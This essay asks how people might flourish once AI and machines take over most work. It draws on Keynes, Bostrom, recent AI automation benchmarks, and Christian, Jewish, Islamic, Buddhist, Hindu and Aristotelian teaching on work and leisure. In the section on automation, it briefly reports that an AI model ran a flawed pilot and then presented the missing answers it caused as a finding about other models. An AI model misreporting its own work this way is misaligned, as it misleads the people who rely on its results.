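# Human flourishing after labor, and what aligned AI should promote

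## What is in dispute about a good life after labor?

Economists and philosophers have long asked how people would live if machines did most of the work. The best-known modern discussion is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), a short essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Writing during a world depression, Keynes looked past the slump and predicted that in a hundred years people in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times better off. He thought that by then, if there were no important wars and no large rise in population, humanity would have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or be within sight of solving it.

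The essay's famous fifteen-hour week was partly a remedy for having too little to do, though it is easy to read as a forecast of how little work the economy would need. Keynes thought that "the old Adam" would stay strong in people for ages, so that everybody would need some work to be contented, and he wanted to share whatever work remained as widely as possible. He thought three hours a day would be "quite enough".

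This freedom worried Keynes. He argued that evolution had fitted human beings for the struggle for subsistence, and that the end of that struggle would deprive them of their traditional purpose. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", and believed he could already see one among the wives of well-to-do men, who no longer had to cook and clean and had found nothing more amusing to do. He thought the idle rich, the "advance guard" of the leisured future, had mostly failed at leisure. Keynes offered no evidence for this beyond his own impressions of the well-off, but the problem of how to use freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well" has outlasted his forecast.

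Keynes thought people would need some work to be content, at least for a long time to come. Yet he also mocked the "purposive" man, who always puts off enjoyment, and looked forward to a society that would honor people who take direct enjoyment in things. This leaves open whether the need to strive is part of human nature or a habit that people picked up under scarcity and could drop.

Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour work week has done badly so far. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls it "far off the mark." Fifteen hours a week comes to 780 hours a year, while full-time workers typically work between 1,500 and 2,500, according to Michael Cholbi in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*. Keynes himself gave one possible explanation. He wrote that people can satisfy their absolute needs, but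 that their relative needs, which come from the desire to be above their neighbors, may have no limit.

### What "after labor" could mean

Work could become optional if machines can do the jobs, everyone has an income without working, and people who want a job can still find one. It could become unavailable if nobody will pay a person for what a machine does better and more cheaply. Or some people could lose their work while others keep theirs.

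These situations raise different questions. If work is optional, the question is whether a person who could work but doesn't is missing something or owes something. If work is unavailable, nobody has that choice, and the question is whether everyone has lost something valuable at once. In the divided society, people also compare themselves with their neighbors. The economist Daron Acemoglu has written that a society in which few work "while many stay at home does not look enticing", a remark that Spencer (2026) quotes and criticizes in *Envisioning the Future of Work*. Keynes's plan to spread the remaining work thinly was a way to avoid that division.

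In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026) concentrates on the divided society, where people lose their jobs while those around them still treat a job as the mark of a respectable adult. He sees this as a long and possibly painful transition. Scripter grants fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that the harms of unemployment may not carry over to a world where nobody has worked for a long time. Studies of people without jobs today therefore bear most directly on the divided society, and much less on the other two cases.

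It also matters how much machines take over besides jobs. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose at all. He distinguishes two levels of the problem, which Matthew Hammerton's 2024 review of the book explains clearly. Under shallow redundancy, paid work is unnecessary, but other effort can still be useful. An accountant replaced by software could take up running, and she would still need to do it herself to get its benefits. Under deep redundancy, nearly all practical effort is unnecessary. Bostrom gives the example of tiny robots that condition the body during sleep. With them, the accountant would not need to run either.

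Bostrom considers job loss the "relatively superficial" problem of the two and thinks a richer culture of hobbies, arts and conversation could largely solve it. He is also fairly optimistic about deep redundancy, partly because people could take on artificial challenges. Hammerton remarks that many readers will wonder why anyone should care about sleeping robots now. Bostrom's two replies are that civilization may be close to consequential choices about what future it wants, and that extreme cases help isolate what people value. The second reply applies even if nobody ever builds the robots, because in ordinary life a morning run brings health, pleasure, pride and company together, and it is hard to tell which of them made the run worthwhile.

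### Work, effort, leisure and idleness

Traditions that seem to disagree about "work" often mean different things by it. In Cholbi's example, the anarchist Bob Black opened a 1985 essay by declaring that no one should ever work, but he defined work as forced labor. People in his ideal society could still choose to produce things for one another. Catholic teaching, by contrast, presents work as a sign of human dignity, yet a pope and Black could both approve of someone choosing to tend a vegetable garden.

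Paid work is activity that people do for wages or profit, so it includes employees and shopkeepers but not volunteers or stay-at-home parents. Cholbi prefers a broader definition, which counts people as working whenever they set out to provide something that others could use or enjoy. On that definition, looking after an aged father is work whether or not it is paid. The difference matters because many critics of work, and many writers on automation, are concerned only with employment. Scripter, for example, uses "work" to mean paid employment.

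Effort is exertion against difficulty. It often accompanies paid work, but either can occur without the other. An actor may enjoy performing so much that it hardly feels like a strain, and medical researchers pay their subjects mostly to sit still and endure. An amateur climber exerts herself to exhaustion without pay.

Leisure is time free from necessity. Aristotle's word for it, *schole*, more narrowly means free time used for activities worth doing for their own sake. Leisure has some goods that nobody can delegate. As Cholbi notes, you cannot hire someone to enjoy a concert for you. Idleness is inactivity. Keynes quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever", which is idleness and not what Aristotle would have called leisure.

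The claim that people need work can mean that they need to earn, to be useful, to exert themselves or to have something to do. Shallow redundancy removes the chance to earn, but people can still meet most of the other needs. A grandmother who looks after the children, for example, is as useful as before. Under deep redundancy, a machine might look after them better, which would put her usefulness in doubt too, although she could still exert herself.

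### What makes a life go well

People who agree on what all these words mean may still disagree about flourishing, which is a life going well as a whole. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp uses the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories, and treats perfectionism as a kind of objective-list theory.

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. For a hedonist, losing a job is bad for someone only if it leaves them with less pleasure or more pain over their lifetime.

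Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if informed. On this view, a man who wants others to need his skills is worse off once they stop needing them, however cheerful he feels.

Objective-list theory is the view that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Its defenders have to decide whether achievement or contribution belongs on the list. Crisp concedes that they can rely only on reflective judgment, but adds that hedonists and desire theorists are in no better position.

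Perfectionism is the view that a good life develops human capacities, a view that would explain why the list of goods includes knowledge, for example. Political perfectionism adds that the state may promote such lives.

These theories often lead to the same advice. A hedonist and a perfectionist can both tell a friend to learn the cello, one for the enjoyment and the other for the skill. They disagree if the friend can have all the enjoyment without the practice. Very capable machines might make that possible, which is why this old disagreement now matters in practice.

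Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and values it ought to, and which values those are is part of the dispute. A default is what an AI system does or suggests when nobody has told it otherwise. For example, if a man who has just lost his job asks a chatbot how to fill his week without saying what he cares about, its default might be to suggest retraining, volunteering, prayer or a long rest.

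### How far automation has come

By late 2026 AI systems can do much of the work that people do at computers, but they still cannot do most jobs in full. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, as "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a computer user can do. He notes that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

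The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test because it uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared and that the later model Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise from October 2025 to July 2026 and gives the later figure as 16.1%. Some of the gain may come from the software around the models, which the testers also improved. Fable 5 still failed on more than four projects in five, though Anthropic has released stronger models since.

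Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November results, none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an earlier round of the test, held in October. The top-scoring models in that round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, each met on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch would hold an employee to. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a cluttered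 chart, while a human designer drew a simple one. The group dropped one task from the test, a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks. When a model's output meets two thirds of the standard, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, but once a model meets the whole standard, people will hand the task over to it.

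Nobody knows how much human work AI will replace. Scripter collects forecasts that differ widely. In 2021, before the current AI systems existed, one group of economists wrote that industrialized countries would have more job openings than workers for the next two decades. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could automate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Spencer observes that past predictions of the end of work have been wrong. Bostrom allows that even with very capable machines, new desires, ambitious social projects and competition for status could keep people working indefinitely.

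The question of how to live after labor is therefore conditional on automation going much further. How much further depends on the version of the question. A world where nearly all effort is pointless would require technology that does not exist, while a society where only some people lose their work would require much less automation.

### The two disputes

One dispute is about whether a good life requires paid work, or at least effort or being useful to somebody. Perhaps a person could instead flourish on friendship, worship, games and pleasure, and the feeling that these aren't enough is only an ingrained urge to work.

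The other dispute is about who or what may promote an answer. It is separate because, as Crisp points out, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone could be certain that grand opera is better for people than television and still oppose any attempt to steer them toward it.

In political argument, people tend to combine the question of whether work is good for people with the question of what governments should promote. Spencer describes prominent economists, including Acemoglu, who think work is good for people and so want policies that preserve good jobs. They reject a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because it provides money without work. "Post-work" writers think most work under capitalism is meaningless, and they support a basic income along with full automation. Spencer finds both camps one-sided and argues for shorter hours and better jobs.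 All three programs would have a government act on some view of how work affects people's lives, but some philosophers deny that a just state may favor one view of the good life over another.

Keynes had only governments, economists and public morals to consider. AI companies now also influence how people use free time, because they shape what their systems suggest to someone with a free week and no idea what to do with it.

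## What do religious traditions say work is for?

Religious teachers have long disagreed about the value of work. Some hold that God, or the order of the universe, requires everyone to work. Others regard work as a burden people bear because they have to eat. Both views appear within the same religion, and sometimes in readings of the same verse.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether people would lose anything their religion requires of them if machines met every need. Hardly any of the writers below considered that question, but many discussed people who already had all they needed, such as monks living on donations, rich merchants, wives with many servants and the blessed in Paradise. These discussions are the best available guide to what their teaching implies about machines.

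### Work before and after the fall

In Genesis, God puts the first man in the garden of Eden to till it and keep it (2:15). After the man and the woman eat the forbidden fruit, God curses the ground and tells the man that he will eat bread by the sweat of his face (3:19). The man therefore has work before he sins, and toil is his punishment. A reader can conclude from the garden that God made people to work, or find in the curse a reason to hope for release from toil.

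Readers of Genesis have disagreed about what Adam did in Eden. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, wrote that God made people to busy themselves with something and that Adam's gardening was pleasant and free of weariness. In *Avot de-Rabbi Natan*, an early rabbinic collection, Rabbi Simeon ben Elazar teaches that Adam tasted nothing until he had worked. But the author of *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a Jewish retelling of the Bible from about the eighth century, asked what work there was in a garden where the trees grew by themselves and a river watered them. He concluded that Adam's task was instead to study the Torah and keep its commandments.

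Apart from providing a living, work has four main purposes in these traditions. It can be a service to other people, a discipline for the worker, a share in God's creation of the world (co-creation), or a penance for sin. Abundance would affect each differently. For example, a machine that bakes everyone's bread may leave a baker with nobody to feed, but he could still bake as a discipline.

### Catholic teaching: a duty that depends on need, or part of being human?

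The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas came close to answering the question about machines in *Whether religious are bound to manual labor*, which asks whether monks and friars must work with their hands. He counted any lawful way of earning a living as manual labor, including a watchman's or a courier's work, and gave such labor four aims: getting food, preventing idleness, curbing bodily desire and having something to give to the poor. He argued that only the need for food creates a general duty to work, and only for people with no other lawful means of support. Fasting also curbs desire, and meditating on scripture also prevents idleness. He concluded that a person who could live without eating "would not be bound to work with one's hands".

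*Thomas Aquinas and the Qualification of Monastic Labor* describes the early monasteries in Egypt as large, coordinated communities of labor. Augustine scolded monks who refused to work. Aquinas reinterpreted Augustine and Saint Paul to lighten the duty to work, partly because he belonged to a new kind of religious order. His reasoning applies beyond friars because he held that monks and laypeople have the same obligation. If machines fed everyone, he would have to say that the general duty to work had lapsed.

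Modern popes have put more weight on what work does for the person doing it. In *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) distinguished two senses of work. Work in the objective sense is what people do to the world and the technology they use, from herding animals to building microprocessors. Work in the subjective sense is the activity of a person who plans, decides and develops by working. When a bricklayer builds a wall, the wall and her tools belong to the objective side, and her growth in skill and responsibility to the subjective side. He held that the dignity of work comes mainly from the subjective side, and wrote that through work a person becomes "more a human being".

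A bricklayer grows by building a wall, and she loses that growth if a machine builds it for her. John Paul II warned in 1981 that technology, though an ally of human work, can become almost an "enemy" of workers when mechanization takes away their satisfaction, creativity and responsibility, or their jobs. In his view, people could lose something important even if all their material needs were met.

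John Paul II defined work very broadly, as any manual or intellectual activity that people can recognize as work, including the daily labor of women who run homes and bring up children. Plenty of work in this sense would remain under shallow redundancy, where only paid work becomes unnecessary. Deep redundancy is harder for his account to address, because he described work as activity directed at something outside the worker and did not consider whether building a wall that nobody needs would still make the builder more human.

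In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence, Leo XIV (2026) urged readers to protect the dignity of work as digital technology changes society. He also warned against making efficiency the ultimate measure of value, because people then come to see themselves as projects to optimize. In his view, people lose none of their worth when a machine outperforms them.

Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that giving the poor money should be a provisional measure and that the larger aim is a dignified life through work. On this view, a basic income would deal with poverty but would not give people that dignified life. But not everything the popes value depends on having a job. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, praised reading stories to a child and keeping an elderly person company as forms of care that make people human.

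Aquinas made the duty to work depend on need, while John Paul II called work a fundamental dimension of human existence. These may be different kinds of claim, since people can need something without having a duty to pursue it. The human body needs vitamin C, for example, but going without it isn't a sin. People could likewise need work in order to flourish, even when they no longer have a duty to earn a living. But not all Catholics rank work so highly, and the philosopher Josef Pieper placed contemplation above it.

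### The Protestant calling

Medieval Christians mostly used "calling" for the life of a priest, monk or nun. Martin Luther, who began the Protestant Reformation in Germany, extended it to cobblers, mothers and magistrates. He taught that good works do not earn salvation and that God does not need them. In his view, a cobbler served God by making good shoes for neighbors who needed them.

Luther's comments on Psalm 147 complicate the idea that a calling would lose its point once the neighbor had a machine for making shoes. He wrote that God could easily give people grain without any ploughing or planting, but does not wish to. He called farmers and rulers God's "masks", behind which God does the real providing. If God has never needed farmers, then the reason for farming cannot be that people would otherwise have no grain. Luther did not consider whether God might one day provide through machines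 instead.

Calvin also saw a calling as a discipline. In the *Institutes* he compared it to a sentry's post, which God assigns so that people will not wander restlessly through life. He thought no work was too lowly to shine in God's sight. The English Puritan Richard Baxter later wrote that wealth may excuse a man from some dirty jobs, but that he owes some kind of service as much as the poorest man does. This view is the opposite of Aquinas's, and it implies that people made rich by machines would still have to find something useful to do.

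In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the German sociologist Max Weber argued that the Calvinist way of life helped to create the "spirit" of modern capitalism, the sense that working and earning are duties in themselves. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nobody could change the decision. Anxious believers looked for signs that they were among the saved, and their pastors recommended tireless work as a way to gain confidence. These believers also distrusted luxury, so they saved and reinvested what they earned. Weber thought the sense of duty had outlived the faith, and that people now worked hard because the economy forced them to.

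Historians and economists have disputed nearly every step of Weber's argument. Merchants and bankers flourished in Catholic Florence and Antwerp, though Weber could answer that he was explaining an attitude, not the existence of trade. R. H. Tawney, in *Religion and the Rise of Capitalism* (1926), argued that commerce also changed Puritanism. Davide Cantoni (2015) compared 272 cities in the German lands between 1300 and 1900 and found no effect of Protestantism on their growth. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, in *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer, but that this could be explained by their higher literacy, which came from Protestants wanting everyone to read the Bible.

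These results count against Weber's account of economic growth more than against his claim that Protestantism taught people to see work as a moral duty. In *Does a Protestant Work Ethic Exist?* (2013), André van Hoorn and Robbert Maseland used surveys of about 150,000 people in 82 societies and found that unemployment lowers wellbeing more among Protestants than among others, and more in historically Protestant societies than elsewhere. This comparison can't prove that religion is the cause. But if it is, part of the misery of unemployment comes from beliefs people have learned about work, and a different upbringing might reduce it.

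### Judaism: the Sabbath and the farmer's dilemma

The commandment to keep the Sabbath mentions six days of labor and forbids work on the seventh. Rabbinic law lists thirty-nine categories of forbidden labor ("forty-less-one" in the traditional phrase, as translated in Sefaria's *TKE Talmud Tuesdays*). The rabbis connected the list with the crafts that the Israelites used to build their desert sanctuary, so for a day people stop deliberately making and changing things. The categories have little to do with effort. A man may carry a heavy chair across his own dining room on the Sabbath, but he may not write two letters of the alphabet.

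The Sabbath gives observant Jews a weekly experience of life without work. They cook and prepare for it in advance, and regard it as the best day of the week. The Talmud calls it one-sixtieth of the world to come. On this view, work fills most of life but is not its purpose.

The rabbis of the Talmud disagreed about whether Torah study should leave room for earning a living. The Posen Library's *Torah Study with or without Work* translates a debate (Berakhot 35b) about how to reconcile two verses. In one, God tells Joshua to keep the Torah on his lips day and night, and in the other, the Israelites are promised that they will gather their grain. Rabbi Ishmael concludes that people should combine study with ordinary work. Rabbi Simeon ben Yohai objects that a man who ploughs, sows, harvests, threshes and winnows, each in its season, will never have time for Torah. He says that when Israel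 does God's will, others will do its work, and he cites Isaiah's promise that strangers will feed its flocks.

For Rabbi Simeon, machines could be the "others", and they would be a blessing because nobody would have to plough in anyone else's place. Rabbi Ishmael's view of machines is harder to infer, because he may have valued farming only as the normal way to stay alive.

The Talmud then quotes Abaye, a later rabbi, as saying that many people followed Rabbi Ishmael and succeeded, while many followed Rabbi Simeon and did not. Abaye doesn't explain why Rabbi Simeon's followers failed. If hunger was the reason, machines would remove the obstacle. The next lines support this reading, since in them the rabbi Rava asks his students to stay away during the two months of harvest and pressing so that they won't worry about food all year. But if they failed because few people can study all day, machines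 would make the failure more common. Some Jewish communities now support men who study full time, which provides a modern test.

A ruling in the Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, offers an even closer parallel to a world in which machines do the work. It lists the household tasks that a wife owes her husband and releases her from more of them with each maidservant she brings to the marriage. With four, she may sit in an armchair. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with this majority view. He says that even if she brought a hundred maidservants, her husband should make her work in wool, because idleness leads to unchastity. Rabban Simeon ben Gamaliel adds that idleness leads to a kind of mental decay. The rabbis are discussing only wives here, and their worry about chastity reflects that. Still, Rabbi Eliezer regards work as a discipline that people need however many servants they have.

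### Islam: earning enough, and then freedom

The early jurist Muhammad al-Shaybani, who died around 805, wrote a short book on *kasb*, the earning of a livelihood. It survives only inside a commentary that al-Sarakhsi wrote more than two centuries later. Melchert, in *Shaybānī and Contemporary Renunciant Piety*, accepts only the direct quotations as al-Shaybani's own. In one of them, al-Shaybani says that seeking gain is a duty for every Muslim, just as seeking knowledge is.

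The excerpts in *Imam Muḥammad Ibn al-Ḥasan al-Shaybānī on Earning a Livelihood* (Setia, 2012) set limits on the duty to earn. A Muslim must earn enough to keep up his strength, because he cannot perform his religious duties without food. He must also pay his debts and support his wife, his small children and any elderly parents who are poor. After that he is "at liberty". He may earn more if he avoids conceit and excess, though the text recommends not piling up wealth as the safer course. If machines provided for the whole family and nobody was in debt, this reasoning would leave no duty to earn, much as in Aquinas.

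Other parts of the text give work a value that machines would threaten. Al-Shaybani points out that Muslims wash and cover themselves to pray, which takes a jug, a bucket, a well rope and cloth. The potter, the ropemaker and the weaver therefore help others to worship. If a machine wove the cloth, the worshipper could still pray, but the weaver would no longer contribute. The text also cites a saying of the Prophet that the vexations of earning a living can expiate certain sins that neither fasting nor prayer can. Aquinas thought that fasting could replace labor as a way to subdue the body. Taken literally, the saying allows no such replacement for expiating these sins, so a world without the worry of earning a living would lack a remedy for them. However, the text uses the saying to defend humble trades and does not argue for keeping people worried.

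Al-Shaybani was arguing against real opponents. Melchert describes Muslim ascetics who distrusted or rejected the pursuit of gain, among them Maryam of Basra, who stopped seeking a livelihood after she heard the Quranic verse that places people's sustenance in heaven. A ninth-century writer reports that Shaqiq al-Balkhi considered any pursuit of gain a sin. Both would presumably welcome machines that spared them from having to earn a living, but not a life of luxury. Al-Shaybani himself warned that God will hold people to account for whatever they have beyond what they need.

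A saying in one of the most respected hadith collections, *Sahih al-Bukhari 2348*, describes work in Paradise, where nobody needs to work. A man there asks God for permission to farm. God asks whether he doesn't already have the pleasures he likes. The man says he does, but he likes to cultivate the land. He sows, and in the blink of an eye the crop ripens and stands as high as mountains. God tells him to take it, since nothing satisfies him. IslamWeb's *You are not satisfied with anything* quotes the medieval scholar Ibn Hajar, who took this remark to describe the human tendency to always ask for more. So the story presents the wish to work as a harmless restlessness that God indulges. The man has no duty to farm, and the instant harvest leaves him little farming to do.

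### Buddhism: who is really ploughing?

An early Buddhist text describes a farmer, Kasi Bharadvaja, who is handing out food when the Buddha comes for alms. In the translation on Access to Insight, an online library of Buddhist texts, the farmer says that he ploughs and sows before he eats, and that the Buddha should do the same. The Buddha replies that he does. The farmer asks where his plough is, and the Buddha answers in verse that faith is his seed, wisdom his yoke and plough, and mindfulness his ploughshare and goad (BuddhaNet's translation). His harvest is freedom from death and suffering.

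The Buddha agrees with a farmer that people should work for their food, and claims that meditation is work. Traditional monastic rules forbid monks to dig the ground, store food overnight, or eat anything they haven't been given, so monks depend on laypeople every day. In return, monks teach, and donors gain merit by giving. Machines could produce all the food without changing a monk's main task, since nobody else can be mindful for him. But they could damage the relationship between monks and laypeople if laypeople came to feel that monks no longer needed them.

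Zen monks in China came to see daily labor as part of their training. Tradition credits the ninth-century master Baizhang with the rule "a day without work is a day without food". In the best-known story about him, his students pity the old man and hide his tools, and he refuses to eat until they return them. Historians doubt that Baizhang wrote the monastic code that bears his name, but the story shows what later Zen monks admired. He thought he should work even though there was enough food and others were glad to do the work. For these monks, a machine that did the hoeing would take away some of the practice.

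The economist E. F. Schumacher turned such ideas into a modern program in his essay "Buddhist Economics" (1966). He wrote that work should let people use and develop their faculties, help them overcome self-centeredness by joining others in a common task, and produce the goods that a decent life requires. Full automation would take over the third function and leave people to find the other two elsewhere. Schumacher distinguished tools that increase a worker's skill, such as a carpet loom, from machines that take over the skilled part of the work, such as a power loom. But his essay is a weak guide to Buddhism as a whole, because he also drew on followers of Gandhi, and his praise of productive labor is closer to Baizhang's view than to the example of the Buddha, who lived on alms.

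### Hinduism: action without its fruits

The *Bhagavad Gita*, one of the most widely read Hindu scriptures, opens with the warrior Arjuna refusing to fight. The god Krishna tells him that he has a right to action but not to its fruits (2:47), and that he should do his duty without attachment to what he gets from it. By this reasoning, Arjuna might still have a duty to act even if a machine supplied all the fruits.

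In the *Gita*, Krishna says that he has nothing to gain in the three worlds, yet he goes on working, because if he stopped, people would follow his example and the worlds would fall into ruin (3:22–24). This supports continued action amid plenty, but the purpose of the action is to hold the world together. If machines did that as well, people could keep only the detached attitude and whatever duties remained. Krishna adds that it is better to do one's own duty badly than another's well (3:35), which could console a person whom a machine outperforms. But the duties he means are those of the hereditary classes of ancient India, and the reformer B. R. Ambedkar attacked the book for defending them.

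Hindus have also disagreed about whether everyone must keep acting. The *Gita* itself says that a person who finds contentment in the self has nothing left to do (3:17). The philosopher Shankara taught around the eighth century that knowledge liberates people and that those who have it renounce works. The nationalist leader B. G. Tilak, writing in a British prison, read the same book as a call to energetic action. If abundance made labor unnecessary, the wise would lose nothing on Shankara's reading, but on Tilak's they would need to find another duty to perform.

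### What abundance would do to each purpose

Penance seems to be the purpose most threatened by the end of work, because it depends on hardship. John Paul II called the toil of work a small part of the Cross of Christ, which a believer can accept in union with him. But he was describing the toil people already face, and he welcomed machines that lighten it. Christians would still have many other occasions for penance, because suffering would not end with toil. Leo XIV wrote that humanity often flourishes through its limitations, and his examples include illness, rejection and the death of someone we love.

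Discipline could survive, but people would have to choose it. A baker who needs the money gets up at four whether he feels like it or not. If he didn't need the money, he would need some other reason to get up. Aquinas could worry less about this because his friars already lived under a rule, with fixed hours of prayer and a superior to notice who was missing. Most people have nothing like that apart from a job or a school. If religious writers are right about idleness, abundance would make communities with demanding rules more useful.

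Service depends on what the other person needs. A contributor to Dominicana, a journal of Dominican friars, reads Aquinas's four aims of labor as steps of a spiritual ascent that starts with getting food and ends with giving alms. Complete material abundance would remove both the first and last steps, because nobody would have to work for food or need alms. People might still need company from each other, though. An old woman may want a visit from her grandson rather than from a machine, however charming. Under deep redundancy the machine might be better company by every measure, and the value of the visit would then have to come from the fact that it was her grandson who visited.

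Co-creation is the hardest purpose to judge. Leo XIV wrote that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and he reminded developers that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity. But John Paul II thought that every individual takes part in creation through work, so a few thousand developers cannot do it on behalf of everyone else. His emphasis on the worker suggests that a woman who plants a garden still shares in creation even if a robot grows better roses, though this is less clear if her plants need nothing from her.

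### The objection from scarcity

Critics can reply that all these purposes were ways of dignifying work that people had to do anyway. The teachings come from societies where most people farmed and where a healthy person who did nothing ate food that others had worked to produce. Saint Paul's rule that anyone who will not work should not eat makes sense in such a society. Bertrand Russell argued in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) that the powerful had taught the poor to see hard work as a duty so that the poor would keep supporting them, and that modern machinery had made this morality obsolete.

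The usual religious answer begins with Eden, where the man tends the garden before there is any shortage. Believers can add that their teachers often demanded work from people who had plenty. Baxter refused to excuse the rich from work, which fits badly with Russell's suspicion, and Baizhang insisted on working even though food was waiting for him. Believers can also point out that an idea may be true whatever circumstances first made it attractive. People probably learned to value honesty because they had to trade and cooperate, but that is no reason to start lying if they no longer have to do either.

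This answer only partly succeeds. Farmers told the story of Eden, and they might well have imagined even a perfect life as pleasant farming. Religious pictures of a perfect life also differ on whether it includes work. Isaiah's people still build houses and plant vineyards in the new creation, while John Paul II wrote of a final "rest" that God reserves for his servants. The objection is strongest against a universal duty to earn, which Aquinas and al-Shaybani themselves tied to need. It is weaker against the belief that God made people to look after something, because that belief never depended on people having to work for food. Someone who doesn't share the faith would need another reason to accept that belief, such as an account of human nature on which people do badly without work.

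## Does an Aristotelian good life need work, or leisure?

Aristotle based his ethics on an account of human nature and concluded that people do badly without activity, but he did not think the activity had to be work. In his view, people work to have leisure, and anyone who has to earn a living has little chance of living well. Modern philosophers have drawn on him both to demand better jobs and to argue that people could flourish without jobs.

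### The function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that nearly everyone calls the highest good happiness, but people disagree about what happiness is. Some translators render his word, *eudaimonia*, as "flourishing". To find out what happiness is, he asked whether human beings have a function.

Aristotle concluded that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life because a short time is not enough. He started from the idea of a function. A flute-player's function is to play the flute, and a good flute-player plays it well. Carpenters and tanners have functions too, as do the eye, the hand and the foot, so he thought that a human being as a whole should also have one. It had to be something that sets humans apart. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which left the active life of the part of a person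 that has reason. A good human being lives that life well, which means living it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.

The word "activity" matters for anyone with a lot of free time. Aristotle pointed out that a man could have virtue and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would seriously call him happy. On this view, a woman who has learned five languages likewise gets little good from them if she never uses them.

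The argument has weak points. An eye has a function because it does something for the body, but it isn't obvious that a person does anything comparable for some larger whole. Humans also do many things that no other animal does, such as cooking and collecting stamps, so Aristotle needs some further ground for picking out reason. Machines that reason don't add to this problem, because Aristotle thought that the gods reason too and so cannot have needed reason to be unique to humans. And a person who wants to understand a proof still has to do so themselves, even if a machine already understands it.

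### Leisure, amusement and rest

Aristotle ranked activities partly by asking what people do them for. He wrote that "we are busy that we may have leisure", just as we make war to have peace. Statesmen, too, aim at something beyond politics, such as honors or the happiness of the citizens. Contemplation, by which he meant understanding the highest truths, aims at nothing beyond itself, so he ranked it first and the life of justice, courage and the other moral virtues second.

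Part of Aristotle's case for contemplation fits a world of abundance well. He argued that the gods would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits, and that they have no dangers to face and nobody to give money to. With action ruled out, and production even more so, only contemplation is left for them. People whose machines met every need and removed every danger would likewise have few occasions for courage or generosity, but they could still try to understand things.

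Aristotle thought that even comfortable people need the moral virtues. He wrote in the *Politics* that those who live in the Islands of the Blest, the paradise of Greek myth, would need justice and temperance more than anyone, because good fortune tends to make people insolent. They would also need philosophy, to have something to do with their leisure.

Aristotle asked what people should do when they are at leisure, and he ruled out amusement because that would make amusement the purpose of life. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he called it "silly and utterly childish" to work hard for the sake of amusement. He regarded amusement as a medicine that tired people take so that they can go back to what they were doing. A nurse who watches a quiz show after work is resting. If she sings Bach with a choir on Sunday because she loves the music, she is at leisure, even though singing takes more effort.

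Aristotelian leisure therefore includes effort. Aristotle wrote that a virtuous life "requires exertion", and he meant this to apply outside working hours too. He would have seen nothing wrong with the nurse's quiz show after a long shift, because she needs to recover. But if nobody worked long shifts, people would have much less to recover from, and a life of quiz shows would mostly be rest they didn't need.

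### Why Aristotle looked down on paid work

In Aristotle's ideal city, citizens may not be craftsmen, traders or farmers, because people need leisure to develop virtue and take part in politics, and because he thought paid jobs "absorb and degrade the mind". He also wrote that what a man does for himself, for his friends or for the sake of excellence is worthy of a free man, but the same action can be servile if he does it for others. His example was the professional musician, who plays to please his listeners and lets their bad taste shape even the way he moves.

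These reasons are not equally convincing today. A three-day week would largely answer the complaint that work takes too much time. The complaint that work degrades the mind is fair for some assembly-line jobs but not for surgery. The complaint about serving others is the least convincing, because it would count against a nurse who works for her patients' sake. Aristotle conceded that even apparently menial tasks can be an honor for free young men if the purpose is right.

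Mardosas (2024) notes in *Meaningful Work, Post-Work, and Contemporary Aristotelianism* that democratic Athens admired the skill of its artisans, and that Aristotle was arguing against that culture.

In Aristotle's *Politics*, slaves do necessary work such as weaving. He wrote that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre by themselves, like Daedalus's legendary self-moving statues, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He did not expect this to happen and used the example to explain what he thought slaves were for, though modern readers often take it as a prophecy of automation.

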